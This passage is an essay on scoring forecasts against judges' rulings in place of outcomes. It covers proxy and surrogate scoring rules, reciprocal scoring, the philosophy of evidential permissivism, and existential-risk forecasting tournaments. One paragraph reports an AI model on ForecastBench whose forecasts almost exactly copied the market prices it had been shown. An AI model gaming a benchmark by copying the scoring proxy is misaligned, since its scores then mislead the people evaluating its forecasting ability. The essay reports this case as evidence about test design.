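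The third case concerned the Democratic nomination, where Alexander gave Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders, Kamala Harris and Beto O'Rourke each a 20% chance of leading the field. Only one person can lead, so if any of the four did, one of the four forecasts would come true and the set would look well calibrated. Mowshowitz objected that the four were never equally likely. Biden was a former vice president who led most of the polls, and O'Rourke was a congressman who had lost a close Senate race.

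### Alexander's reply

Alexander agreed with most of these criticisms but did not know how much his agreement was worth. Mowshowitz might have shown him his errors, or the two might have thought alike because both knew how 2019 ended, which Alexander had not known in December 2018. He still thought that Trump's hold on his party had looked much weaker then, when an inexperienced president was bungling a government shutdown and some Republicans were beginning to grumble. He wrote that perhaps 70% was silly even so, "but I don't know how to surgically remove my hindsight". He conceded that Mowshowitz was right about May, but doubted that anybody could have convinced him a year earlier, or should have been able to.

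Mowshowitz admitted that he couldn't be sure he was playing fair either. But if hindsight had controlled his grades, they would all have leaned toward what happened, and only some did, including those for May and for Trump's nomination. He thought 90% was too confident for Trump staying in office and 95% too confident for Xi Jinping staying in power, even though both men stayed. That is some evidence that he judged the forecasts independently of the outcome, although one grader's verdicts on one person's forecasts cannot show how much hindsight remained.

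The exchange also led Mowshowitz to judge one forecast less harshly. He had graded Alexander's 20% chance of Biden leading as if Biden were already a candidate. Alexander pointed out that when he made his forecasts in December 2018, nobody knew whether Biden would run, and that a few months later the market probability was only in the low 70s. If Biden had a 70% chance of running, a 20% chance of leading meant about a 29% chance of leading if he ran. Alexander's figure was also above the market price at the time, and he had made money by betting on Biden. Mowshowitz still thought 20% was too low, but now called it a much smaller and more understandable mistake.

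They also disagreed about whether to call such a forecast wrong. Alexander thought that Silver had done as well as anyone could with the information available and deserved no criticism. He was still inclined to call the forecast intelligently made but wrong, because it gave the winner less than 50%, and he considered the difference semantic. Mowshowitz replied that if 75% is the best answer the evidence allows, calling the forecaster wrong when the event fails to happen is both incorrect and harmful, because people come to admire whoever sounded certain and turned out lucky. He mentioned a scene in the film *Zero Dark Thirty* in which an analyst says she is 100% sure where Osama bin Laden is, to sound confident in a meeting.

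Mowshowitz argues that most people never get a long-term score, and that others would mostly ignore it if they did. This is his answer to defenders of judging by outcomes, who would say that a long record exposes false certainty. He offers anecdotes rather than data, but Baron and Hershey's card experiment is consistent with his claim, since participants were more willing to hand their next decision to someone who had merely been lucky.

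### What the judges need

On this view, a single forecast of a one-off event can be good or bad whatever happens, and the outcome is only one more piece of evidence about which it was, so judges need not wait for it. Mowshowitz, for example, wrote before the 2020 election that anyone who made either candidate a huge favorite was wrong, and would almost certainly still look wrong afterwards, whoever won.

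Judges need a record of what people knew at the time to make such rulings. Market prices are useful where they exist, because later events cannot change them, but Alexander observed that forecasts are most valuable on questions that have no market. Mowshowitz suggests that forecasters write down their basic reasoning along with their probabilities. That makes it harder for anyone to misrepresent the past and lets judges give a lower score to a forecast that came true for reasons the forecaster had not foreseen.

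Judges also need ways to keep their knowledge of the result from biasing them. Baron and Hershey conclude that understanding outcome bias is not enough to eliminate it, and recommend rethinking the decision from the decider's position. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which drawing attention to deciders' intentions before the rating reduced the bias.

Judges must also decide which evidence counts, since a forecaster may have reasoned well from what they knew but neglected to look further. One reader of Mowshowitz's essay argued that the only sound way to reach a high probability for Trump in 2016 was to study polling errors by demographic group and discover that the polls overstated Hillary Clinton's support among white voters without degrees. Judges might rule that a higher figure was justified if a diligent forecaster could have found this out, but they should not if it would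 have taken months of work with data that few people had. Courts similarly ask in negligence cases what a careful person would have checked.

Howard's work offers one way to judge whether information was worth buying. He imagines a clairvoyant who can reveal any uncertain fact for a fee, and calculates the most that a decider should pay. Suppose a man who cares only about his average winnings faces Baron and Hershey's choice between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. The gamble is worth 0.8 × $300 = $240 on average, so he should take it. If a clairvoyant told him the result in advance, he would gamble when he was going to win and take the $200 otherwise, for an average of 0.8 × $300 + 0.2 × $200 = $280. The information is therefore worth $40. If he refused to pay $50 for it, then gambled and lost, he would have been right to refuse even though paying would have left him with more money.

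## How to score a forecast against a judge's probability

The simplest way to score a forecast against a panel's ruling on what probability the evidence supported is to use that ruling in place of the outcome in the Brier score. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) worked out when forecasters scored this way do best by reporting what they believe. They wanted to score forecasts sooner, because an intelligence agency hiring forecasters can't wait for enough of their predictions to come due, and someone forecasting whether people will reach Mars by 2030 may not trust the organizers to be around to pay. But the mathematics works for any proxy, meaning a number used in place of the outcome, so it also covers a ruling that a panel issues years after the forecast.

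### The quadratic rule

Write q for the forecast, as in the Brier score, and r for the ruling. Witkowski and colleagues give the forecast a score of

1 − (q − r)²

where 1 is perfect. It is simpler to drop the "1 −" and treat (q − r)² as a penalty, so that lower is better. If a panel rules that 5% was justified, a forecast of 8% gets a penalty of 0.0009 and a forecast of 50% gets 0.2025.

Forecasters have to choose q without knowing r, since equally careful panels could reach different rulings from the same evidence. Let m be the average of the rulings that might come. Writing q − r as (q − m) + (m − r) and squaring gives

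(q − r)² = (q − m)² + 2(q − m)(m − r) + (m − r)²

The difference m − r averages zero, so the middle term drops out:

expected penalty = (q − m)² + variance of r

The variance is the average squared distance between r and m, and the forecast doesn't affect it. The forecaster therefore minimizes the expected penalty by reporting m.

Let p be the justified probability, and suppose the forecaster has worked it out. If panels are right on average, the average ruling m equals p, and any report other than p has a higher expected penalty. If panels are wrong on average for some value of p, reporting m instead of p lowers the expected penalty by (p − m)². So the rule is strictly proper exactly when the ruling is right on average for every value of p. Individual rulings can still be wrong. For example, when 5% is justified, a panel that rules 2% half the time and 8% the other half is right on average.

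The outcome is also an unbiased proxy, meaning that it is right on average. If an event has probability p, its outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the outcome averages p. We can know this without trusting a panel. Using the outcome as r turns the penalty back into the Brier score, so scoring forecasts on outcomes is a special case of scoring them on a proxy.

The drawback of using the outcome as a proxy for p is noise. When p is 5%, the outcome's variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so its standard deviation is about 22 percentage points. No unbiased proxy r between 0 and 1 can have a higher variance. Since r² ≤ r in that range, the average of r² is at most p, so the variance is at most p − p². Only a proxy that is always 0 or 1 reaches that limit. A panel can therefore reduce the noise, but it may introduce bias, and which matters more depends on the number of questions.

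### The logarithmic version

The other widely used rule gives a forecast of q a penalty of −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. A ruling can weight the two:

−r ln q − (1 − r) ln(1 − q)

Because r only multiplies the logarithms, averaging over the possible rulings replaces r with m. The slope of the average score as q changes is (1 − m)/(1 − q) − m/q, which is zero only when q = m. The logarithmic rule is therefore proper under the same condition as the quadratic one.

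The two rules can still disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better, which Waghmare and Ziegel consider unavoidable when ranking forecasts with proper scoring rules. Suppose a panel decides that 5% was justified. The table shows how much worse each forecast scores than a forecast of exactly 5%.

| Forecast | Quadratic loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0024 | 0.148 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
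| 12% | 0.0049 | 0.029 |

If the judge's probability is 5%, the quadratic rule gives a forecast of 0.1% a better score than a forecast of 12%, because 0.1% is 4.9 percentage points too low and 12% is 7 points too high. The logarithmic rule gives 12% the better score, because 0.1% is too low by a factor of 50. For rare disasters, the logarithmic ranking often makes more sense. A government that spent on prevention in proportion to the risk would spend a fiftieth of the right amount if it believed the 0.1% forecast, and a little over twice the right amount if it believed the 12% forecast.

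The logarithmic penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite whenever the judge's probability is above zero. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, kept their scores finite by changing forecasts of 0% to 1% and forecasts of 100% to 99%. Questions about rare disasters would need a much lower cutoff, because with a 1% cutoff a forecaster who said zero would score the same as one who said 1%.

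### Why it pays to guess the ruling

The proof assumes that the forecaster expects the panel to be right on average. Clara doesn't expect this, because only she noticed that the red balls in the urn were larger. She believes the probability is 30% but expects the panel to rule that it was 10%. Her expected penalty is therefore (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04 if she reports 30%, and zero if she reports 10%. If she were scored against the outcome instead, she would expect a penalty 0.04 lower from reporting 30% than from reporting 10%.

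A forecaster who believes p and expects an average ruling of m expects to lose (p − m)² by reporting p instead of m. This incentive to misreport doesn't depend on whether the forecaster is right about the event, and even someone who wrongly thinks the panel is too alarmist has a reason to raise their number. Organizers therefore need forecasters to believe that the panel will be fair. If many forecasters adjust toward the panel's known opinions, their agreement with it shows very little.

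The best remedy is for Clara's evidence to reach the judges. If she writes down what she noticed about the balls and they believe her, they will rule 30% and she loses nothing. Delaying the ruling may also help, since private knowledge often becomes public, but by then the judges may know the result and lean toward it. Organizers could also base part of the score on the outcome. If the outcome has weight w and the ruling has the rest, the best report is wp + (1 − w)m. With equal weights, Clara's best report is 20%, which halves her understatement of the probability.

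Forecasters must also not see the proxy in advance. *The copier line*, a forum post about AI systems' scores on the benchmark ForecastBench, compares their forecasts with the market prices for the same questions. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. One model's forecasts almost perfectly matched the prices it had been shown. If the market price had been the proxy, a program that only copied it would have scored perfectly.

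### Medians, ranges and one-word verdicts

A panel of judges has to combine its members' probabilities, and when these are small, the mean and the median can be far apart. Suppose 5% is justified and three judges say 1%, 5% and 25%, so one is too low by a factor of five and another is too high by the same factor. The median is 5%, but the mean is a little over 10%. If judges usually err like this, a panel that publishes the mean is biased upward, and forecasters will score best by exaggerating the risk too.

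The median also does slightly better than the mean on ordinary forecasting questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives Brier scores of 0.1110 for the median forecast of superforecasters (people who ranked near the top in earlier tournaments) and 0.1123 for their mean. The gap was wider for members of the public, at 0.1450 for the median and 0.1586 for the mean.

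The organizers can also change the penalty. Squaring the distance between q and r leads forecasters to report the mean of the rulings they expect, whereas leaving it unsquared leads them to report the median. Witkowski and colleagues show that a penalty of the second kind is proper if the justified probability is the median of the possible rulings. The unsquared distance fails when the proxy is the outcome, because the median outcome of a 5% event is zero, so forecasters would report zero instead of 5%. It can work with a panel if the panel is as likely to rule too high as too low.

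Judges who can't settle on one number may prefer to give a range, such as 2% to 10%. Mowshowitz measured how far forecasts of Trump's victory fell outside a range of 20% to 40%, and a panel could likewise penalize only forecasts outside its range. But then a forecaster who believes the probability is 3% and wants to alarm people can say 10% without penalty. A forecaster who is unsure where the range will end also has a reason to shift their forecast toward the middle of the range they expect.

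Averaging the squared penalty over the whole range restores the incentive to give a single best number. If the range has midpoint c and width w, and every value in it counts equally, the average is

(q − c)² + w²/12

The width of the panel's range adds the same amount to every forecaster's penalty, so their ranking depends only on the midpoint. Forecasters are therefore ranked as if the panel had picked 6%, even though it said it couldn't choose a single probability.

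If the organizers only want to know which of two forecasts was better, they can use the panel's whole range. Under the quadratic rule, the forecast closer to the ruling wins, so the winner changes only at the midpoint between the two forecasts. For 5% and 30%, the midpoint is 17.5%, which is above the panel's range, so 5% wins wherever in the range the justified probability lies. For 1% and 10%, the midpoint is 5.5%, which is inside the range, so the panel has not decided between them.

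A verdict of only "too high" or "too low" is harder to score than a probability. If the organizers only checked that each forecaster got equal numbers of both verdicts, a person could pass by saying 99% on half of the questions and 1% on the rest. These verdicts are more useful when several people have forecast the same event. If the panel calls 4% too low and 15% too high, it has in effect given a range of 4% to 15%.

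The panel could also choose a threshold in advance, such as 5%, and rule only on whether the justified probability was above it. Forecasters would state the probability of an "above" verdict, and the Brier score would reward honest answers. However, forecasters would answer close to 100% whether they were sure the justified probability was 6% or sure it was 60%.

### A test on 98 questions

Witkowski and colleagues tested the quadratic rule on data from the Good Judgment Project, which forecast world events for US intelligence agencies. They used 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions from the 2013–14 season, taking each person's average forecast from a question's first week.

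No panel had ruled on these questions, so the researchers made a proxy from the forecasters' own average, a, by pushing it away from 50%:

proxy = a² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

This adjustment turns 70% into 84%. They explain it with a coin that is equally likely to favor heads 80% of the time or tails 80% of the time. Two people each toss it once in private, and both see heads. Each should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 68%. But someone who knew about both tosses would say 76%, so the average of the two forecasts is too close to 50%. If both people had watched the same toss, 68% would be right. Judges who have all read the same file also share their evidence, so their average needs much less adjustment.

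The researchers tested whether proxy scores could identify the better of two forecasters. For each of 210 pairs with at least 60 questions in common, they used the outcomes of 30 randomly chosen questions to check who was better. They then scored the pair on up to 30 other questions, once with the outcomes and once with the proxy. The table gives the results for 30 questions.

| Scored on | Agreed with the check | Estimated chance of picking the better forecaster |
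|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 71% | 82% |
| Proxy | 65% | 73% |

The last column allows for mistakes in the check. If a set of 30 outcomes identifies the better forecaster with probability c, two separate sets give the same result with probability c² + (1 − c)². The results matched 71% of the time, so c is about 82%.

The proxy was slightly ahead of outcomes with four questions or fewer, presumably because it is less noisy, and behind with five or more. It did better at a different task, predicting who would have the better Brier score on the same 30 questions once they were settled. It was right 71% of the time, as often as predictions based on outcomes from 30 other questions.

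A former member of the Good Judgment Project wrote in the newsletter article *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that scores of this kind are "almost as effective" as scores based on results, which is a little generous for this test. Tossing a coin would pick the better forecaster half the time. Scores based on outcomes improved on that by 32 percentage points, and scores based on the proxy improved on it by 23. That is still a good result for a method that needs no outcomes. But the proxy was a crowd's forecast, made before the events, and a panel looking back might do better or worse. The forecasters also had no reason to guess the proxy, because nobody had told them about it.

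### Correcting for a judge's known errors

The proxy's success rate seemed to be leveling off below that of outcomes, which suggests that the crowd's average was slightly biased. If the organizers know how often a judge errs, they can correct for it. Liu and colleagues do this for a judge who says only whether an event happened. Let e⁺ be the share of actual events that the judge misses, and e⁻ the share of non-events that the judge wrongly reports as events. Write S₁ for the forecast's Brier score if the event happened and S₀ for its score if it did not. The corrected penalties are

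judge says yes: [(1 − e⁻)S₁ − e⁺S₀] / (1 − e⁺ − e⁻)

judge says no: [(1 − e⁺)S₀ − e⁻S₁] / (1 − e⁺ − e⁻)

A forecast of 30% has S₁ = 0.49 and S₀ = 0.09. If the judge misses 20% of events and raises false alarms on 10% of non-events, the penalty is 0.604 when the judge says yes and 0.033 when the judge says no. If the event happened, the judge says yes 80% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.8 × 0.604 + 0.2 × 0.033 = 0.49, which equals S₁. If it did not happen, the same calculation gives 0.09, which equals S₀. The expected score is therefore the same as with the true outcomes, but the score is noisier. The noise grows as e⁺ + e⁻ approaches 1, where the judge's answers are unrelated to whether the event happened.

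Liu and colleagues also show how to estimate the error rates without knowing any outcomes. They treat other forecasters as the judges and turn each probability into a yes or no by a random draw, so that a 70% becomes a yes seven times in ten. Then they count how often one forecaster's draw is a yes, how often two forecasters' draws both are, and how often three are. If a share s of the events happen, these three frequencies should be

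s(1 − e⁺) + (1 − s)e⁻

s(1 − e⁺)² + (1 − s)(e⁻)²

s(1 − e⁺)³ + (1 − s)(e⁻)³

Three equations are enough to find the three unknowns if the organizers know whether more or less than half of the events happen. The method assumes that the questions are similar and that forecasters err independently of one another. Experts who have read the same papers and trust the same models may all miss the same event, and their agreement would look like accuracy.

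Rare events make the estimates much worse. Liu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error in the estimated rates, which grows in proportion to 1/η², where

η = s(1 − s)(1 − e⁺ − e⁻)²

With the error rates from the example, η is about 0.12 if half of the events happen and 0.005 if 1% do. For the same number of questions, the limit on the error is more than 600 times higher in the 1% case. Actual errors may be well below that limit, but the judge's miss rate is hard to estimate when events are rare. Among 1,000 events with a 1% chance each, about ten happen, and we can estimate the miss rate only from those ten. The judge would raise about eight true alarms and 99 false ones. If a type of catastrophe has never happened, we have no cases from which to estimate the miss rate.

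This method is also poorly suited to rulings on justified probability. Suppose a panel has counted the balls in the urn and says 10% before every draw. Converting each ruling into a random yes or no gives a yes 10% of the time whether the ball is red or not, so e⁺ is 0.9, e⁻ is 0.1 and the formula divides by zero. The panel is exactly right about the justified probability, and the quadratic rule would work perfectly with its rulings. But surrogate scoring is designed to estimate the scores that outcomes would have given, so it needs judges who know something about which balls were red.

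The surrogate scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true Brier scores in nine of 14 sets of human forecasts and quiz answers, although they made forecasters look about 20% more accurate than they were. Of the people in the top 10% by surrogate score, 40% were also in the top 10% by Brier score. When each question had only four or five forecasts, the simpler proxy rule kept a correlation above 0.8 in more of the datasets than the surrogate scores did.

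The correction may not matter much for choosing which forecasters to rely on. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) used five such scores, including the proxy and surrogate scores, to select the best forecasters in the same kind of data, then averaged their forecasts. The averages were more accurate than the results of four established methods, and the choice among the five scores made no significant difference.

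### Forecasters who predict each other

All of these tests rescored forecasts that people had made for other purposes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, instead told people in advance that other people's judgments would decide their scores. In reciprocal scoring, skilled forecasters split into two groups, and each person tries to predict the other group's median forecast. Both groups forecast at the same time, so hindsight cannot affect the target.

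In their first study, a randomized experiment in June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the price of oil, the number of new COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in New York. For each quantity they gave a median estimate and four other percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. One group competed for $100 prizes for being closest to the actual results, and a second for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In a third group, the same prizes were awarded by lottery.

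The table shows the typical error in each group, on a scale where 0 is the lottery group's average and lower is better.

| Group | Error of median estimates | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on the panel's forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on results | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters, scored on results | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure (first column), people scored on judgments did as well as people scored on results (p = 0.40), and both groups did better than the lottery group. The first two groups also spent about the same time on the survey (44 and 41 minutes).

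People scored on results did better on the second measure (p = 0.03), but that measure rewards people for making their ranges too narrow. It adds up the squared distances between the result and all five percentiles, and a forecaster minimizes that total by giving the same best guess five times. The results group's typical range was narrower than the other group's on eight of the ten questions and the same width on the other two, so its lead may not reflect better forecasting.

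This is good evidence that scoring people against a panel's judgments doesn't have to make them careless. It is weaker evidence about whether such scoring tempts them to guess the panel's opinion. Participants were told that superforecasters were known to be very accurate, so the best way to win was "by being as accurate as possible". They also had little reason to think they knew more than the panel about oil prices or the weather. All ten questions concerned quantities with plenty of past data, whereas a panel on AI risk would judge the probability of something without precedent.

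The second study used questions closer to the kind that nobody can settle. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly rated forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies, such as a national mask mandate. The prize depended on how close each person came to the other team's median. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies by lives saved in 2020 in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

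However, the prize rewarded agreement, so agreement does not show that the answers were good. The forecasters' median estimate for deaths in 2021 without new policies was about 110,000, and they typically put only a 5% chance on more than 300,000. The actual number had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Karger and colleagues cite a later European study that found limits on large gatherings among the least effective measures, as the forecasters had predicted. But the forecasters ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found little evidence for such orders.

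A survey after the tournament shows that some forecasters are tempted to guess. Of the 19 people who completed it, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, and put the typical difference at about 15%. Asked about possible reasons, seven people said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's even if it was inaccurate. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they had information that the other team lacked.

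### Agreeing on a lazy answer

An older problem with rewarding people for predicting each other's predictions is that it can discourage careful work. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modeling. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. If two of them say 100 million, the third would lose the prize by doing the modeling and saying 500 million.

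One conscientious forecaster can rule out the lazy answers if the others know that somebody in the group will do the work whatever happens, the prize is worth the effort, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number. The last condition is the hardest to meet on a contested subject. If careful people reach very different answers, a forecaster may find it safer to predict a familiar round number than the result of someone else's research.

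Karger and colleagues also consider a forecaster who has read an important article in a language that few others know. They suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that anyone could find and pass on, but they don't help someone like the proliferation specialists who predicted Pakistan's nuclear test if the other team draws a different conclusion from the same facts. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, which organizers can make harder by keeping the teams anonymous or adding more teams.

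The method's inventors, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), call scores based on other people's judgments a "silver standard" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, and do not treat them as a full substitute for outcomes. They would trust such scores only where the scores are shown to help reduce noise or bias, or predict things that organizers can check. They propose asking forecasters to predict both the event and the other team's median forecast for each long-range question. Forecasters would get a score for predicting the median within days, while the event forecast would take decades to score.

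Organizers would still have to choose whose median to use as the target. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters with subject experts who took part in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 short-term questions settled by mid-2025, so that record gives no reason to prefer either group's median. But if the groups disagree about a long-term risk, which forecasters score well will depend on which group the organizers choose.

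## Whether the evidence supports a single probability

If experts and superforecasters reach different rulings from the same evidence, at least one group may have made a mistake, which better arguments could in principle correct. Alternatively, the evidence may be consistent with both rulings, in which case two careful panels could disagree indefinitely.

### Uniqueness and permissivism

Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational attitude toward a claim, such as a degree of belief of 5%. The philosophers Roger White and Richard Feldman defend it. Permissivism is the view that some evidence allows more than one rational attitude, so that two people can know the same things, reason faultlessly and still disagree. Thomas Kelly defends this view, as does Schoenfield in *Permission to Believe* (2014).

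Many permissivists accept that some evidence supports only one probability, as Horowitz notes in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”*. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair should give heads 50%, and someone who has counted the balls in an urn and found that 10% are red should give drawing a red ball 10%. The dispute is about messier evidence.

White's best-known argument for uniqueness involves two pills, one that makes people believe a claim and one that makes them disbelieve it. If the evidence permits both beliefs, someone who swallows a pill at random will end up with a rational belief, just as if they had studied the evidence. Yet studying the evidence is surely a better way to reach the truth.

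Schoenfield replies that people weigh evidence by their own standards, which they trust to lead them to the truth. A random pill might give them a belief that conflicts with those standards, or replace the standards with ones they trust less, so they have good reason to refuse it. They cannot justify their standards without relying on them, but believers in uniqueness have the same problem.

This is a good defense of the person who holds the belief. It helps a panel less, because Schoenfield concedes that the pill and the evidence may look equally good "from some neutral standpoint", and a panel is supposed to be neutral. *An Argument For Uniqueness About Evidential Support* (2016) reports another reply, from Kelly, that White's arguments show at most that one person cannot have two rational answers to choose from. Different people, including members of the same panel, might still have different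 rational answers.

The strongest argument for permissivism is that nothing seems to make one exact number correct. Schoenfield asks how confident we should be that there are more than 300 elephants. General principles, such as preferring the best explanation or matching known chances, don't yield a single number. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to construct rules that would, and failed. Similarly, a believer in uniqueness has to say that seeing some exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, makes it rational to believe that all ravens are black, but seeing 27 would not be enough.

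Disagreement among competent people also suggests that evidence can be permissive. Gideon Rosen's example is paleontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Alvin Goldman points out that two people rarely share all their evidence, since each has lived a different life. Schoenfield answers that the evidence about dinosaurs is mostly in books and papers that any paleontologist can read. If we counted everything else in a person's life as relevant, we could no longer say that a paleontologist has more relevant evidence than a philosopher, since the philosopher may have more evidence about unrelated things.

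*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* objects that permissivists cannot explain when evidence is permissive, why it is, or how permissive it is. A panel would need to know the last of these, because if 3% is justified and a forecaster said 12%, the panel has to decide whether 12% is also reasonable or a mistake.

Kelly offers one possible explanation, in which two people with the same evidence about an election give the Democrat 70% and 60% because one cares more about believing truths and the other about avoiding errors. Horowitz replies that this does not work if people measure accuracy with proper scoring rules, because someone who believes 60% has no reason under any such rule to move to 70%. *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* (2020) defends the related idea that people may rationally differ in their attitudes to the risk of error and so respond differently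 to the same evidence.

People might also start from different probabilities. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a factor that depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two judges agree that everything learned about AI up to the date of a forecast multiplies the odds of catastrophe by five. If they started at 0.1% and 5%, they should end at about 0.5% and 21%. A panel like this could agree on how much the evidence should have moved a forecaster but not on what probability the forecaster should have given.

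*Extreme Permissivism Revisited* calls permissivism about degrees of belief "extremely popular" among philosophers, but argues that the same evidence never permits one person to believe a claim and another to believe its opposite. That limit wouldn't settle most disputes about AI catastrophe, because someone who gives it a 0.4% chance and someone who gives it 3% both believe it won't happen.

### A number, a range or a finding of error

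Schoenfield later suggested, in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, that on some views the dispute is close to merely verbal. In practice, the dispute affects what a panel can announce and how the organizers should use the announcement.

If uniqueness is true, judges who disagree may have different evidence, or one of them may have made a mistake. A third possibility, mentioned in the paper defending uniqueness, is that the only rational attitude is an imprecise one covering both views. So even someone who accepts uniqueness might want the panel to announce a range.

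*Could've Thought Otherwise* takes a position between the two camps by comparing the weighing of evidence to polling. The evidence supports one answer, but even good judges reach slightly different estimates of it, just as good pollsters do. On this view, a panel should report its average as the best estimate, perhaps with a margin of error. A larger panel would be more precise, unless its members are all biased in the same direction.

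If permissivism is true, every figure in a range of 2% to 10% may be fully justified for somebody. Averaging the penalty over the range would then be unfair because it favors forecasts near the middle, but giving every forecast in the range the same score would let people exaggerate within it. A permissivist panel therefore has to choose between treating reasonable forecasters equally and giving them a reason to be honest.

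Both camps can accept the more modest judgment that a particular forecast was unreasonable. This requires only that no sensible way of weighing the evidence leads to the forecast, or that the forecast contradicts something else the forecaster believed.

### Whose evidence counts

The panel must also know whether to consider the evidence the forecaster had, the evidence that was public, or the evidence a diligent person would have found. This choice can matter more than any disagreement among the judges. In the example of the urn with the larger red balls, the public count supported a 10% probability of drawing red, but what Clara had noticed supported 30%.

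Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, work out how to separate a lack of evidence from poor use of it. Write p for the probability supported by everything published up to the forecast date, h for the probability supported by what the forecaster had read, and q for the forecast. The difference between p and h is an information gap, and the difference between h and q is a reporting gap. Under the quadratic rule,

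average of (p − q)² = average of (p − h)² + average of (h − q)²

Suppose the evidence a forecaster has read supports 20%, but they report 30%. The full record would support 10% in two cases out of three and 40% in the third, for an average of 20%. The information gap then adds 0.02 to the average penalty and the reporting gap adds 0.01, making the full penalty 0.03.

The penalties add up only on average. If the full record happens to support 40%, the forecaster's mistaken 30% is closer than the 20% they should have reported. A panel that used only the full record would reward this mistake. Luck can therefore distort scores based on evidence, as it can scores based on outcomes.

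Ye and colleagues trained an AI model to search a news archive and forecast events, then measured how much it improved at finding articles and at forecasting from them. The archive excluded anything published after the forecast date. They gave the articles that the model found before and after training to four AI readers that could not search for more. All four forecast better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016 on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model forecast better by 0.058 to 0.060. It also forecast better by 0.035 with no articles, so part of its lead came from better guesses without news.

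Most of the measured improvement therefore came from reporting, but this does not show how large either gap was initially. The researchers also needed the outcomes of 230 events, which no panel on AI catastrophe will have. Such a panel could still use this design by asking one group of judges to read only the forecaster's file and another to read the full public record. If the forecast matched only the first group's ruling, the forecaster reasoned well from too little evidence.

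Judging people only on what they had read would give them no reason to read more. Ye and colleagues tested a rival system that had learned to forecast from articles selected in advance. It made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the same model without that training. Its forecasts were slightly worse on one set of questions and slightly better on another.

Someone choosing whom to rely on should care about both gaps, so a panel advising them should use the evidence a diligent person would have found. The forecaster's own file is a fairer basis for judging how well the forecaster reasoned. It may include things the public could not know, such as an alarming, unpublished test result at an AI company.

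### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether people who share their evidence come to agree about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who answered 172 questions on AI, nuclear war, disease and other subjects. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate and bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts.

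The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the forecasts for human extinction from AI by 2100 in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

| Extinction from AI by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | About 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction from any cause, the experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

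Four months of discussion barely changed participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because no result was likely to embarrass them for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how much risk other participants would forecast.

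This explanation fits uniqueness, since people who look only for confirmation are making a mistake. The possibility that participants never really absorbed each other's evidence fits it too. In an online discussion of the results, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and struggling with notes that others had written in a hurry. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such a complex subject. Dropout was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters.

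Other results suggest that some disagreement would remain even if people shared their evidence. People who rated the risk from AI higher also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and disease, although evidence about one of these has limited bearing on the others. In a follow-up study, the institute traced much of the disagreement about AI to differences in worldview. A permissivist could say that people reasonably started from different worldviews, but the tournament's results cannot establish this.

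The results of the 38 short-term questions already settled did not show whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. The experts did predict AI progress better. On four AI benchmarks, they gave what happened an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. That is a reason to trust the experts more about how quickly AI will improve, but the larger disagreement is about whether very capable AI would kill everyone.

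### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

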